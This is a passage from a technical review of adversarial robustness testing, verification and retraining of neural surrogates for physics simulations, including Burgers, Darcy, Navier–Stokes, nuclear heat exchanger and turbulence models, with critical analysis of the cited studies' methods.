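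A faster variant discards the old δ in every round and takes a full-size step in the new direction. It works well on Burgers' equation, where many different changes cause large errors. It does badly on Navier–Stokes, where it reached an average distance of 85 in a test on three inputs, compared with 255 for the gradual version. A tester who had tried only the fast variant would have understated the failure threefold, and nothing in the results would have revealed the mistake.

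### What the solver's gradient adds

When δ changes, both the surrogate's output and the solver's answer move. In one variable, half the squared error has the slope

(F′ − G′)(F − G),

where F′ and G′ are the slopes of the surrogate and the solver. Suppose the surrogate's prediction is 0.5 too high at the current input. The correct output rises by 6 for each unit of input, and the prediction rises by 4. The slope is (4 − 6) × 0.5 = −1, so the search should lower the input to make the error grow. A search that leaves out the solver's slope gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 and raises the input, which makes the error shrink.

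This happened in the benchmarks. The table gives the mean squared error after each search as a multiple of the error on the unaltered inputs. These multiples are calculated from Sun's averages over 50 Burgers inputs and 20 Darcy inputs.

| Distance the search maximised | Burgers, ε = 0.5 | Burgers, ε = 1 | Darcy, 437 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the surrogate's old output | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.34 |
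| From the solver's old answer | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| From the nearest of 20,000 stored answers | 1.22 | 1.76 | 1.56 |
| From the new answer, surrogate's gradient only | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| From the new answer, both gradients | 2.66 | 6.93 | 11.81 |

Several of these attacks made the surrogate more accurate. Rerunning the solver at each step did not help unless the search also used the solver's gradient. An engineer who saw only the fourth row might have concluded that the surrogate was robust.

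On Navier–Stokes with the cap ε set to 32, the final distance averaged 277 over 20 inputs for the full search, 114 for the search on the surrogate's own output and 68 for the search that kept the solver's original answer. At the largest cap, ε = 64, a variant that ignored part of the solver's gradient reached a slightly larger distance than the full search (330 against 325), so even the full search can miss the worst error.

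Sun also shows a single Navier–Stokes input on which the full search raised the loss from 34.82 to 263.9, a factor of about 7.6. The final loss is close to the average for the same cap, but the factor also depends on the surrogate's initial accuracy on that input.

The full search finds changes with visibly finer ripples than the other searches do. Sun's analysis suggests that the surrogate and the solver respond alike to the broad patterns that matter most, so the search has to find disagreement in finer ones. An FNO's spectral layers discard the shortest waves, which probably contributes. The cap on the size of the changes doesn't exclude ripples that no real flow would contain.

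### The price of a differentiable solver

A differentiable solver can supply its own gradient. For Darcy flow, this takes little computation. A full search step takes 0.078 seconds for a batch of 20 inputs, compared with 0.043 seconds without the solver. The Navier–Stokes solver takes 4,000 small time steps, and the gradient calculation has to work backwards through all of them using their intermediate results. One search step for a single input takes 7.2 seconds and about 21 GB of memory. If the program stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest, memory use falls to about 5 GB and each search step takes 16% longer.

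Without such a gradient, the tester would have to estimate it by nudging each grid value up and down, which would take 131,072 solver runs per search step on the Navier–Stokes grid. Some engineering codes include an adjoint solver, which computes how a result depends on the inputs. Sun notes that this would be enough if it covers the inputs under attack.

### The Jacobian-error measure

The same gradient gives a quick measure of how fragile a surrogate is at one input, without running a search. Let e = F(x) − G(x) be the error, and let J be the Jacobian of the error, a table of how much each value in e changes with each value in x. The Jacobian-error measure is

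‖Jᵀe‖,

where Jᵀ is again the transposed table. For a very small cap ε, the largest possible increase in half the squared error is about ε‖Jᵀe‖. In the one-variable example, the measure is |−1| = 1. With a cap of 0.01, half the squared error should grow by 0.01, from 0.125 to 0.135. Lowering the input by 0.01 raises the error from 0.5 to 0.52, and half of 0.52² is indeed about 0.135.

Across 150 Burgers tests, the measure had a correlation of 0.997 with the growth that the search found at ε = 0.005, but only 0.60 at ε = 0.4. The two quantities are almost the same by definition for tiny changes, but the measure describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, so the correlation is weaker for larger changes. On 20 Navier–Stokes inputs with the largest cap, the measure predicted the growth less well (0.63) than the sensitivity of the surrogate alone (0.80), which Sun rejects as a measure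 of robustness.

The measure also misses a badly wrong slope where the surrogate's output happens to be exactly right. At such a point e is zero, and so is the measure, even though the error grows as soon as the input changes. The largest stretching factor of J, which Sun also reports, would reveal this fault but takes more computation.

### Retraining with the solver's answers

In solver-integrated training, the program searches near each training batch for inputs the surrogate handles poorly, computes the correct answers with the solver, and updates the surrogate on these altered inputs alone. It then repeats the search against the updated surrogate, so the training examples continue to target its current weaknesses.

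Sun compared several ways of choosing the altered inputs for Burgers' equation, training with each for about 7.4 hours. The table shows the relative L2 error on new inputs like the original training data and on 50 sets of shifted inputs, such as rougher fields, larger amplitudes and square waves. The average for the shifted inputs before retraining is calculated from the individual results.

| Training inputs | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs |
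|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Search on the surrogate's own output | 0.28% | 4.3% |
| Search on distance from old answer | 0.31% | 4.4% |
| Search on distance from new answer, surrogate's gradient only | 0.24% | 4.0% |
| Search on distance from new answer, both gradients | 0.46% | 2.3% |
| Random changes, labelled by the solver | 0.16% | 3.7% |

The full search gave the best result on shifted inputs by a wide margin. Random changes did best on familiar inputs, partly because they need no search and so allow nearly eight times as many passes through the data. In a separate set of tests, the strongest attack on familiar inputs raised the mean squared error to 6.8 millionths for the surrogate trained with random changes and 13.8 millionths for the one trained with the full search. On shifted inputs, the errors were 770 millionths with random changes and 272 millionths with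 the full search.

For a surrogate whose training data already cover the operating envelope, random changes with correct labels may be a better use of computing time than the full search. The full search is worth running when the surrogate will be used in conditions unlike its training data. In either case, the labels must be correct. When Sun kept the old answers as labels for randomly changed inputs, the error after 1,000 passes was 13% on familiar inputs and 16% on shifted ones, much worse than with no retraining.

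The same trade-off is sharper for Darcy flow. After about 24 minutes of training with the full search, the average error on shifted maps fell from 9.1% to 5.2%, but error on familiar maps rose from 2.3% to 4.0%. The comparisons don't include repeated training runs from different random starting points, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Training on the Navier–Stokes equations was too slow to compare methods. One pass through 1,150 training inputs would take about 21 hours on one graphics processor, and Sun stopped after six rounds of training. Accuracy improved on 1,015 of 1,442 test sets. A chart in the paper shows improvement on 364 of 402 sets, but it leaves out 80 sets with strongly negative vorticity, of which only two improved. The supplement reports both figures.

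### Searching for a large residual

A cheaper search replaces the solver with the equation itself. The residual is what remains when someone inserts a predicted field into the governing equation. For Burgers' equation it is

r = u_t + u u_x − ν u_xx,

which is zero everywhere for an exact solution. The correct value of the residual is therefore known in advance at every input, so nobody has to compute a new label.

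This idea is most common in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). A PINN solves one problem at a time. It takes a position and a time and returns the solution there. Developers train it by reducing both the residual at sampled points and any mismatch at the boundaries and the starting time. If the points miss a sharp front, the network can be wrong there without increasing the training loss. *PINNs Failure Region Localization and Refinement through White-box Adversarial Attack* (2023) uses projected gradient ascent to find points where the network fails, then trains on them. *RAMS* (2025) similarly moves the sample points towards larger residuals and reports that accuracy improves by orders of magnitude with the same number of points.

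Such a search varies the location within a single problem for a PINN, but for a neural operator it has to vary the problem itself by changing the whole initial field or permeability map. *RAMS* covers both cases. Labelling is again difficult when training uses known solution values instead of the residual. *PIAT* (2022) found that plain adversarial training works poorly for PINNs because a small shift of the input changes the correct answer far more than it does for images.

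"Adversarial training" of PINNs can also refer to methods borrowed from image generation, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the PINN's residuals from zero. *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (Cao, So and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives each sample point a different weight in training but doesn't look for new points. The weights can do harm, for example by fading to zero or by making the total residual grow. In a test on Laplace's equation, errors were lowest when neither network trained much more than the other, so success depends on the training schedule as well as the method.

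### Why a small residual can hide a large error

The main objection to residual-guided searches is that a field can nearly satisfy the equation and still be far from the right solution. Any constant velocity satisfies Burgers' equation exactly, so a surrogate that returned the same constant for every starting field would have zero residual. Checking its output against the initial condition would reveal the error, but only if the surrogate also predicts the field at the starting time.

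For some equations, a prediction with a small residual can also have a large error. The Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = a, describes steady vibration with a driving force a. If the error in a predicted solution is a wave c sin(ωx), its residual is (ω² − κ²) c sin(ωx). When ω² − κ² is 0.01, close to resonance, the error is 100 times as large as the residual.

*Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a more drastic result for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which give the lowest achievable cost of steering a system from each possible state. In a constructed case with at least eight state variables, the average squared residual can be arbitrarily small, and the final condition exactly satisfied, while the error in the solution is arbitrarily large. The paper also proves that, for a wide class of these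 equations, the error must go to zero if the largest residual does. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore train the network on the points where a search finds the largest residual. The guarantee applies to the trained network only if the search has found the true maximum.

A nearly correct solution can also have a large residual. Adding the ripple 0.001 sin(100x) to an exact solution changes it by at most 0.001, but changes u″ by up to 10. A search for large residuals in an equation with second derivatives may therefore find harmless ripples.

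Sun's Darcy tests are consistent with the objection. With 437 switches, the residual-guided search raised the mean squared error by about half, while the search using both of the solver's contributions multiplied it by nearly 12. Training on residual-guided inputs reduced the average error on shifted maps only from 9.1% to 9.0%. Sun could not run the comparison for Burgers and Navier–Stokes because the surrogates return only one final frame or widely spaced frames, which don't give the rate of change in time that the residual needs.

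Defenders of the residual can reply that it requires no solver run, which is decisive when one run takes days. For some equations it also limits the error. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, give the example of the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = a, on an interval of length L with fixed end values:

largest error ≤ (L²/8) × largest residual + largest error at the ends.

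If L is 1, the end values are exact, and the residual never exceeds 0.08, the prediction is within 0.01 of the true solution. This can be established without computing the true solution. Hsiang and colleagues extend bound propagation, the method used for power grids, to the derivatives of the predicted field, which gives a guaranteed upper limit on the residual at every location. The factor that multiplies the residual in the error bound differs for each equation, and near resonance it can be too large for the bound to be useful.

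### Ten small operators and a logic solver

In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (May 2026), Baheri and Laguna Peralta tried to prove that FNOs obey physical rules. An FNO converts fields into waves and back, but on a fixed grid with fixed weights, that whole operation is linear, so a single matrix can replace it. If the network's only nonlinear parts are rectified linear units, a solver can then treat it exactly like an ordinary network, such as the braking-distance network.

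They trained ten FNOs with 85 to 117 parameters on a one-dimensional equation for a chemical that drifts, spreads and decays. The grids had 8, 16 or 32 points. Six networks were entirely linear and four had one layer of rectified linear units. The permitted inputs were concentrations between 0 and 5, with a limit on the difference between neighbouring points. The physical rules were that the average concentration must not rise by more than a tolerance of 0.05, and that no concentration may become negative if every input value is at least 0.1.

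Baheri and Laguna Peralta then used Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to search for violations. They compared it with testing 5,000 random inputs and with a gradient search from ten random starting points.

| Rule and networks | Proved | Counterexample found by Z3 | Undecided in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average concentration, six linear | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average concentration, four with rectified units | 0 | 4 | 0 |
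| No negative values, six linear | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| No negative values, four with rectified units | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Z3 found inputs at which each of the ten networks created mass from nothing, in amounts from 0.12 to 0.64. On seven networks, its violation was the largest found, up to 1.6 times as large as the gradient search's and up to 2.5 times as large as the largest from random inputs. On the four networks with rectified units, however, the gradient search was competitive with Z3 for mass and better for negative values. It found negative concentrations in all four, including the three that Z3 left undecided.

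The two proofs are a modest result because neither case needed a logic solver. When the network and the limits on its inputs are linear, an ordinary linear program can find the lowest possible output at each grid point. The networks are also unusual, because the researchers fitted only the last layer and left the others at random values, so the failures are poor evidence about FNOs that engineers would use.

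Even the smallest network with rectified units has 16 of them, which can be on or off in up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. Baheri and Laguna Peralta estimate that a production FNO would need matrices of at least 4,096 by 4,096, or nearly 17 million entries per layer, which they consider far beyond their method. The tool is part of the difficulty, since Vidot's program for braking distance handled 118 on/off switches on a laptop. Baheri and Laguna Peralta suggest passing their matrices to specialised verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. They also tried a shortcut that replaces the wave calculation with a constant. It handled networks of up to 3,249 parameters in seconds, but its proofs apply only to the simplified network.

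### Between the grid points

A proof on a fixed grid does not cover changes in the input between the grid points. Hsiang and colleagues give the example of a ripple that is zero at all eight points of a grid and rises to 0.2 between them. A verifier that reads only the grid values detects no change in the input, although the ripple raises the operator's true output by 0.1 everywhere.

A method published in November 2026 limits how steeply the input may vary and carries guaranteed bounds through the network as functions of position. The bounds account for the error in approximating each integral. The method handles much larger models than the logic solver does, up to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, and takes at most a few hours on one graphics processor.

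The questions are narrower, however. For the weather model, the certificate bounds the highest temperature predicted anywhere in a region. Hsiang and colleagues define that test for one given input, so it covers every location in the resulting forecast but not other weather conditions. Their residual bounds also apply to one input at a time. The robustness tests cover a range of inputs, but for the Burgers and Poisson examples the permitted change was only 0.001, far too small to represent an operating envelope.

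## A nuclear heat exchanger model: small input changes within bounds

A search can also limit how many inputs change instead of how much each one changes. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) does this with surrogates of a heat exchanger for nuclear power systems, where sensors can't reach the flow inside. It reports that altering fewer than 1% of the inputs can raise the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. The searches changed the predictions a lot, but it's less certain that the new predictions are wrong, because nobody reran the simulation at the altered inputs.

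### Four designs with matching test errors

The heat exchanger is a dimpled tube 0.8 m long with a wavy strip inside. Its surrogate takes 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet, and the heat flux through the wall at 100 points along the tube. It returns the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points on a cross-section near the outlet. Roy and colleagues trained each network on 1,236 simulations and tested it on another 310. They compared four designs:

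- MIMONet encodes the inlet conditions, the heat flux and the location separately, joins the three codes end to end and feeds them to a final network.
- NOMAD adds the codes for the inlet conditions and the heat flux, multiplies the sum by the code for the location, and feeds the result to a final network.
- S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat-flux values one after another and keeps an internal memory, like the LSTMs that predict river flow.
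- POD-DeepONet builds each field by adding up 32 fixed patterns taken from the training fields, and the network predicts only the amount of each pattern.

The models' average errors on the test simulations were between 1.3% and 1.5%, so an engineer would have almost no reason to prefer one over another based on test accuracy.

### The limits and the search

For each test input x, the search maximises

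‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖,

where F is the surrogate and x′ is an altered input that differs from x in at most k of the 102 values. Roy and colleagues set k to 1, 3, 5 and 10. A search succeeds if the result exceeds a threshold, such as 30%.

Every replacement value must lie within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data. For the inlet, this allows speeds from 4.25 to 4.77 m/s and temperatures from 275 to 309 K. The rule does not limit how far a value moves, so the changes, though few, can still be large. For example, an inlet speed of 4.1 m/s may jump to 4.77 m/s, about three quarters of the way across the range in the training data.

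The search method is differential evolution, which needs only the model's outputs. Each candidate in a population lists the inputs to change and their new values. The program creates a new candidate by the rule

new = best + c × (difference between two other candidates),

where c is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If the best candidate sets the inlet speed to 4.6 m/s and two others set it to 4.5 and 4.3, then c = 0.5 gives 4.7. The new candidate replaces an old one only if it changes the prediction more. While the candidates are scattered, the differences between them are large and the search takes long steps. The steps shrink as the candidates gather in one region. Each search ran for up to 150 rounds.

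### Success rates

The table gives the percentage of the 310 test inputs for which the search passed two of the thresholds.

| Design and threshold | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet, 20% | 55.8 | 67.4 | 73.8 | 91.7 |
| NOMAD, 20% | 54.2 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 100 |
| S-DeepONet, 20% | 51.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| POD-DeepONet, 20% | 71.3 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
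| MIMONet, 30% | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 |
| NOMAD, 30% | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| S-DeepONet, 30% | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |
| POD-DeepONet, 30% | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |

Nearly every search pushed the error past 10%, even with one change, but no search with one change pushed it past 40%. S-DeepONet's error passed 40% for 78% of inputs with three changes and for 99% with ten. NOMAD's did so for 17% of inputs with ten changes, and the other two designs' errors never did. The headline claim of a 63% error from altering fewer than 1% of the input values combines two different results. With 102 input values, fewer than 1% means a single value, but the 63% error came from S-DeepONet with several changes.

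POD-DeepONet's success rate at 20% fell slightly when the search could change five inputs instead of three. The largest possible change in the prediction should not shrink when the search can change more inputs, so the search probably missed some of the worst cases. In a separate comparison, a gradient search beat differential evolution on NOMAD with ten changes, 82% to 66%, but did far worse on POD-DeepONet.

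Random changes within the same limits rarely passed the 30% threshold, succeeding for at most 8.7% of inputs. On S-DeepONet with three changes, they succeeded for only 1.0%, compared with 94.5% for differential evolution. Roy and colleagues conclude that the search exploits a structural weakness. But they gave random sampling only 50 tries per input, while differential evolution with three changes could make up to 18,000. If every random try had a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, 50 tries would succeed for 1% of inputs and 18,000 tries for 97%. The chance surely varies between inputs, but random sampling might have come much closer with an equal budget. The methods in the Bombardier study had equal budgets, so that comparison is more informative.

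### Effective perturbation dimension

To explain the differences between designs, Roy and colleagues measured how each network's output responds to small changes in its inputs. Let sᵢ be the sensitivity to input i, meaning the root-sum-square change of the whole predicted field per unit change in that input. The effective perturbation dimension is

d = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₂)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₂²).

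The value d estimates how many inputs the output effectively depends on. For a model with four inputs, sensitivities of 3, 3, 0 and 0 give d = 6²/18 = 2. If all four are 3, d is 12²/36 = 4, and sensitivities of 5, 1, 0 and 0 give 36/26, or about 1.4. Doubling every sensitivity leaves d unchanged, so d measures how concentrated the sensitivity is but not how strong. Roy and colleagues therefore combine it with the average sensitivity per input.

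The last column below is the root-sum-square of all 102 sensitivities, calculated from the paper's averages.

| Design | Effective dimension | Average sensitivity | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 |

According to the paper, MIMONet and NOMAD spread their sensitivity over about 32 inputs, so changing only a few has little effect. S-DeepONet depends mainly on four or five, and its memory carries one odd value into the prediction for every point. POD-DeepONet depends on essentially one input, but its low sensitivity and fixed patterns limit the effect.

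The paper's account of POD-DeepONet is only partly convincing. The network's average sensitivity is low mostly because the average includes 101 inputs that have almost no effect. Its overall sensitivity, the quantity used in the paper's theorem, is only about a quarter below that of the other designs. Because all of this sensitivity is in one input, POD-DeepONet should be the easiest network to disturb with a single change, and it was at the 20% and 30% thresholds. Changing more inputs adds little because the others have almost no effect. The fixed patterns may also help, but MIMONet has none and its largest change was 38%, almost the same as POD-DeepONet's 37%.

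### A changed prediction may be correct

The search maximises a formula that compares the surrogate's prediction at the altered input with its prediction at the original input, without using a simulation at the altered input. Sun showed with the three reference choices that an exact model can fail such a test.

Suppose the inlet speed rises from 4.1 to 4.77 m/s, an increase of 16%. If the flow keeps roughly the same pattern, the velocities in the tube also rise by about 16%, and the pressure drop, which grows roughly with the square of the speed, rises by about 35%. A perfect surrogate would reproduce these changes and so fail at the 10% threshold.

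It could even fail at 30%, because the paper seems to have measured the changes on rescaled outputs. Pressures in the training data lie between 98,450 and 102,380 Pa, so two fields in that range can't differ by more than about 4%. But for searches that passed the 30% threshold, the average change in pressure was between 51% and 73%. Such figures make sense only after rescaling, which maps each output's range to −1 to 1. The middle of the range becomes zero, so a small physical change near the middle can be a large percentage change. A rise from 100,800 to 101,000 Pa is 0.2% in pascals but 52% after rescaling. A correct rise in velocity from 5.0 to 5.8 m/s is 16% in physical units and about 36% after rescaling.

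The paper states that it computed the ordinary test errors of 1.3% to 1.5% without rescaling. If so, the reported rise in error from 1.5% to between 37% and 63% compares numbers on different scales.

Roy and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this objection. As a surrogate's outputs and slopes approach those of the true system, its response to the worst small change approaches the true system's response. A model that responds exactly as the real heat exchanger does is correct, so the theorem shows that the test can't be used to distinguish sensitivity from error. Roy and colleagues instead call it an impossibility result, meaning that accurate models are inevitably vulnerable.

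In the follow-up study, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) give a possible defence. They argue that the solver's answer changes little when the input changes little, so a large change in the prediction must be mostly error. This is reasonable for a tiny change, but the argument doesn't limit how much the solver's answer could change when an input jumps across three quarters of its range, and the heat exchanger study didn't run the solver to find out.

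In an earlier study, *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) did run new simulations of the same heat exchanger, with the inlet speed, inlet temperature and heating strength about 15% outside the training ranges. In 50 such cases, their surrogate's average error rose from 0.95% to only 1.75%, and the largest error was 3.8%. Their network is also called MIMONet but combines its inputs differently, and they sampled conditions instead of searching for the worst. Still, the result suggests that a surrogate can stay quite accurate under large changes in these conditions.

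Roy and colleagues could have checked their worst cases in the same way. Each simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, so 50 would take about two to three days.

### Heat-flux profiles outside the operating envelope

The search can also produce inputs that the heat exchanger would never meet. In every simulation, the heat flux follows the formula

q(z) = A sin(πz/H),

where z is the position along the tube, H is its length and A is the strength of heating. Kobayashi, Tripura and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Reconstruction of Global Radiation from Sparse Sensor Sequences*, used the same simulations for a side experiment and point out that the 100 heat-flux values differ between simulations only through A. Changing one value and leaving the other 99 alone therefore breaks the relation that ties them together.

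The limits allow this because all 100 points share one average and one standard deviation, so any point may take any value from 6,285 to 18,891 W/m². The sine profile is zero at both ends of the tube, so any replacement there creates a sudden jump of at least 6,285 W/m². In the middle, where the flux might be 20,000 W/m², the search may cut one value to less than a third of its neighbours', which are only 8 mm away.

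Roy and colleagues argue that their inputs are realistic by construction. Each value lies within its normal range, and they state that the altered inputs stay inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs. The claim about the convex hull is wrong for the heat flux, because averaging sine profiles of different heights gives another sine profile and cannot produce a spike.

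They also calculate that k changes add at most k to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an input is compared with the data. But this calculation treats the inputs as unrelated, while the full distance accounts for their correlations. When 100 values always move in exact proportion, even a slight departure from that proportion makes the full distance infinite.

The paper also mentions a better defence, that one sensor may be faulty. The input then represents a bad reading rather than a physical state, so it doesn't have to follow the sine curve. The actual flow hasn't changed, so the original solution is the right reference. But an exact simulation would also give a wrong answer if given the wrong inlet speed. This kind of test therefore measures the effect of a bad reading, and only part of the resulting error comes from the surrogate.

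The two objections affect different results. Changing a single inlet condition gives a realistic input, but the new prediction may be right. Changing one heat-flux value gives an unrealistic profile, but a large response is almost certainly wrong, because replacing one of the 100 values alters the total heat by no more than about 1.5%. Some of S-DeepONet's failures with three changes involved only heat-flux values, and its predictions still moved by 43% on average. This is good evidence that the network is too sensitive to small input changes. But because the profiles are unrealistic, these failures aren't counterexamples within the operating envelope, and no other result in the study can be counted as one until someone runs the simulation.

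The sine profiles may also be the main reason networks with matching test errors behaved so differently. Each training input contains 102 values but only three independent numbers: inlet speed, inlet temperature and A. The data therefore don't determine how a network should respond when one heat-flux value changes alone. Different designs respond to such a change differently, and the test simulations can't reveal this because they all have sine profiles too.

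A fairer search could vary A, shift the profile's peak or add a broad bump, then rerun the simulation for the worst inputs. An engineer who expects profiles of other shapes would also need to include them in the training data.

### Active learning with input denoising

The follow-up, dated April 2026, corrects the main fault in the measurement by comparing the surrogate's prediction with the solver's output at the altered input. It also replaces isolated changes with smooth bumps, but it uses a simpler problem, Burgers' equation on a 64-point grid. The bumps cover about 20 grid points and can be up to 0.3 high, about 30% to 60% of a typical input's peak.

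Roy, Chakraborty and Alam tested two remedies. The first is active learning, in which the current model's weaknesses determine the next training examples:

1. Run 50 simulations from smooth starting fields and train the surrogate on them.
2. Use differential evolution to find the bumps that cause the largest errors.
3. Run 20 more simulations, some with similar bumps and the rest with smooth fields.
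4. Retrain the surrogate on all the data and return to step 2, until the total reaches 600 simulations.

At first, at least 40% of each new batch must be smooth. If the error on ordinary inputs rises by more than 10% of its previous value, the program raises this minimum, up to 70%. If accuracy on those inputs is good and improving, the program lowers the minimum, to no less than 30%.

The second remedy is input denoising. A small network D compresses the 64 input values to 32 numbers and expands them again, and the surrogate receives the mixture

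w D(u) + (1 − w) u,

where u is the original input and training sets the weight w between 0 and 1.

Each strategy used 600 simulations. The table gives the relative L2 error on ordinary inputs and on inputs with the bumps the search found.

| Strategy | Ordinary inputs | Inputs from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth training data | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% with random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Smooth data, denoising | 2.59% | 2.64% |
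| Active learning | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning and denoising | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Active learning reduced the error on both searched and ordinary inputs. Random bumps labelled by the solver achieved about three quarters of that reduction on searched inputs, but slightly increased the error on ordinary inputs. Sun's comparison on the same equation also found that random changes with correct labels are a strong alternative to a search.

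The bumps are smooth, which casts doubt on the explanation Roy, Chakraborty and Alam suggest for why denoising helps, that the compression filters out rapid variations and keeps the physically relevant ones. The average and the seven longest waves on the grid, 15 numbers in total, describe a bump almost completely, so it can pass through a bottleneck of 32 numbers. The surrogate also has to keep the bump to give the right answer, because the solver responds to it. Denoising may instead have helped by making the network smoother or easier to train.

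The last row of the table is also odd, because the worst error (0.83%) is lower than the ordinary error (1.21%). On the same inputs, the worst error can't be lower, since the search can use a bump of height zero, which leaves the input unchanged. Either the two figures come from different inputs or the search missed worse cases.

All the figures come from single training runs, and the final test used the same search method that selected the training data. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam call the results preliminary and describe the heat exchanger as a natural next target. Applying the new measurement to it would also show how many of the original failures were real errors.

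## Turbulence and weather: failures that build up over many steps

Most of the surrogates discussed so far make a single prediction from a measured or simulated input. Models of turbulence and weather have to predict further ahead, so they use each prediction as the input for the next, often for hundreds of steps. Researchers call this a rollout. Any error in the first prediction becomes part of the second input, and after a few steps the input may be a state that no real flow would reach and that the training data never included.

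Small violations of physical laws can build up in the same way. Suppose a surrogate of a steadily stirred fluid creates 1% too much energy at every step. A single-step test with a 2% tolerance would pass every step, but after 201 steps the fluid would have more than seven times its original energy.

### The true flow also diverges

A growing gap between two forecasts isn't always a fault. Turbulence is chaotic, which means that a small difference between two starting states grows roughly exponentially until the two flows share only their statistics. If the difference starts at d₀, then after time t it is about

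d = d₀ e^(t/τ),

where τ is the time in which it grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Dai, Mitra and colleagues measured τ for *Staying on the Attractor* using direct numerical simulation, which solves the equations of fluid motion on a grid fine enough for the smallest eddies. It was 1.15 turnover times, where one turnover time is roughly how long the largest eddies take to turn over once. By this formula, two simulations that start 0.1% apart differ by 50% after about 7 turnover times. Starting them ten times closer delays this by only 2.6 turnover times.

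An adversarial search that compared two forecasts ten turnover times ahead would therefore report a huge failure even in an exact model. Recomputing the solver's answer from the altered start, as Sun does, fixes this for short forecasts but not for long ones. A surrogate whose first step was wrong by one part in a million would be 50% wrong after about 15 turnover times, even if it made no further mistakes. Training on such long comparisons also does harm, because the prediction with the lowest expected error is then a blurred average of all the possible futures, which doesn't look like any real flow.

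Chaos doesn't explain the failures in the turbulence study, though. The ordinary network broke down within about one turnover time. In that time, chaos would increase a 5% error, typical of the network's first step, to about 14%, but a rollout that blew up had already multiplied the energy of the flow more than sevenfold.

### Blow-up, freezing and drift

The test flow is a cube of fluid on a grid with 128 points along each side. Random forces stir the fluid at large scales, and the energy passes to smaller and smaller eddies until viscosity turns it into heat. The surrogate is a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes a field at several resolutions. It receives the velocity and pressure at one moment and predicts them a twentieth of a turnover time later.

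Rollouts failed in three ways. In a blow-up, the energy keeps growing. In a freeze, the network returns almost exactly what it received, so the flow stops changing. In statistical drift, the flow keeps changing and its total energy is plausible, but the energy is in eddies of the wrong sizes. One drifting rollout reached twenty times the correct enstrophy, which measures how fast the fluid spins and depends mostly on the small eddies.

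To detect blow-ups, Dai and colleagues recorded the step at which the energy left a range of 0.14 to 7.4 times its starting value. This range is generous, because the energy in long simulations stayed between 0.70 and 1.36 times its average.

An energy check alone can't detect a freeze, because a velocity field that never changes has the same energy at every step. The researchers also measured how much the flow changed per step. In the simulations it changed by 10% to 25%, and they counted a rollout as frozen once it changed by less than 3% for three steps in a row. An FNO trained on the same data kept its energy in range for 408 steps, compared with 13 for the U-Net, but it had frozen by step 17.

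### Where the growth comes from

To find the cause of the blow-ups, the researchers made small changes of equal relative size to the inputs of the solver and the U-Net. They measured how much each change grew or shrank after one step.

| Change to the flow | Growth factor, solver | Growth factor, U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Random fine-scale noise | 0.417 | 1.04 |
| The U-Net's typical error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
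| Worst change found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |

Viscosity removes more than half of the fine noise in one step, but the network carries all of it forward. The worst changes for the network also had almost nothing in common with the worst changes for the real flow. The instability therefore comes from the network. Comparing two distant forecasts could not have shown this.

Violating mass conservation wasn't the main reason the U-Net's energy left the permitted range. When the researchers corrected every predicted field so that equal amounts of fluid entered and left each region, the energy still left the range at step 14, compared with step 13 without the correction.

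### Three searches without a solver

One remedy is to train the network on the states where it fails, but labelling each state takes a new simulation. Chen, Cao and Zhang ran into this problem in a 2026 audit, *Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning surrogates for computational fluid dynamics*. They found FNO and U-Net surrogates of three two-dimensional flows to be fragile under adversarial changes and judged ordinary adversarial training impractical for them, according to Dai and colleagues. *Scientific AI systems require domain aware robustness validation* examines fragility in five fields, including climate modelling and quantum chemistry.

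In three dimensions each simulation takes even more computation, so the turbulence study keeps the solver out of the search. Let f be one step of the surrogate, x a state from the training data and δ the change. Each search pursues one of three objectives:

- To provoke freezing, minimise ‖f(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖, the distance the network moves the flow.
- To provoke a blow-up, maximise ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖, where g(x) = f(x) − x is the change the network predicts.
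- To provoke a breach of physics, maximise log r + |log(E₁/E₀)|, where r measures how far the output violates incompressibility, and E₀ and E₁ are the energies before and after the step.

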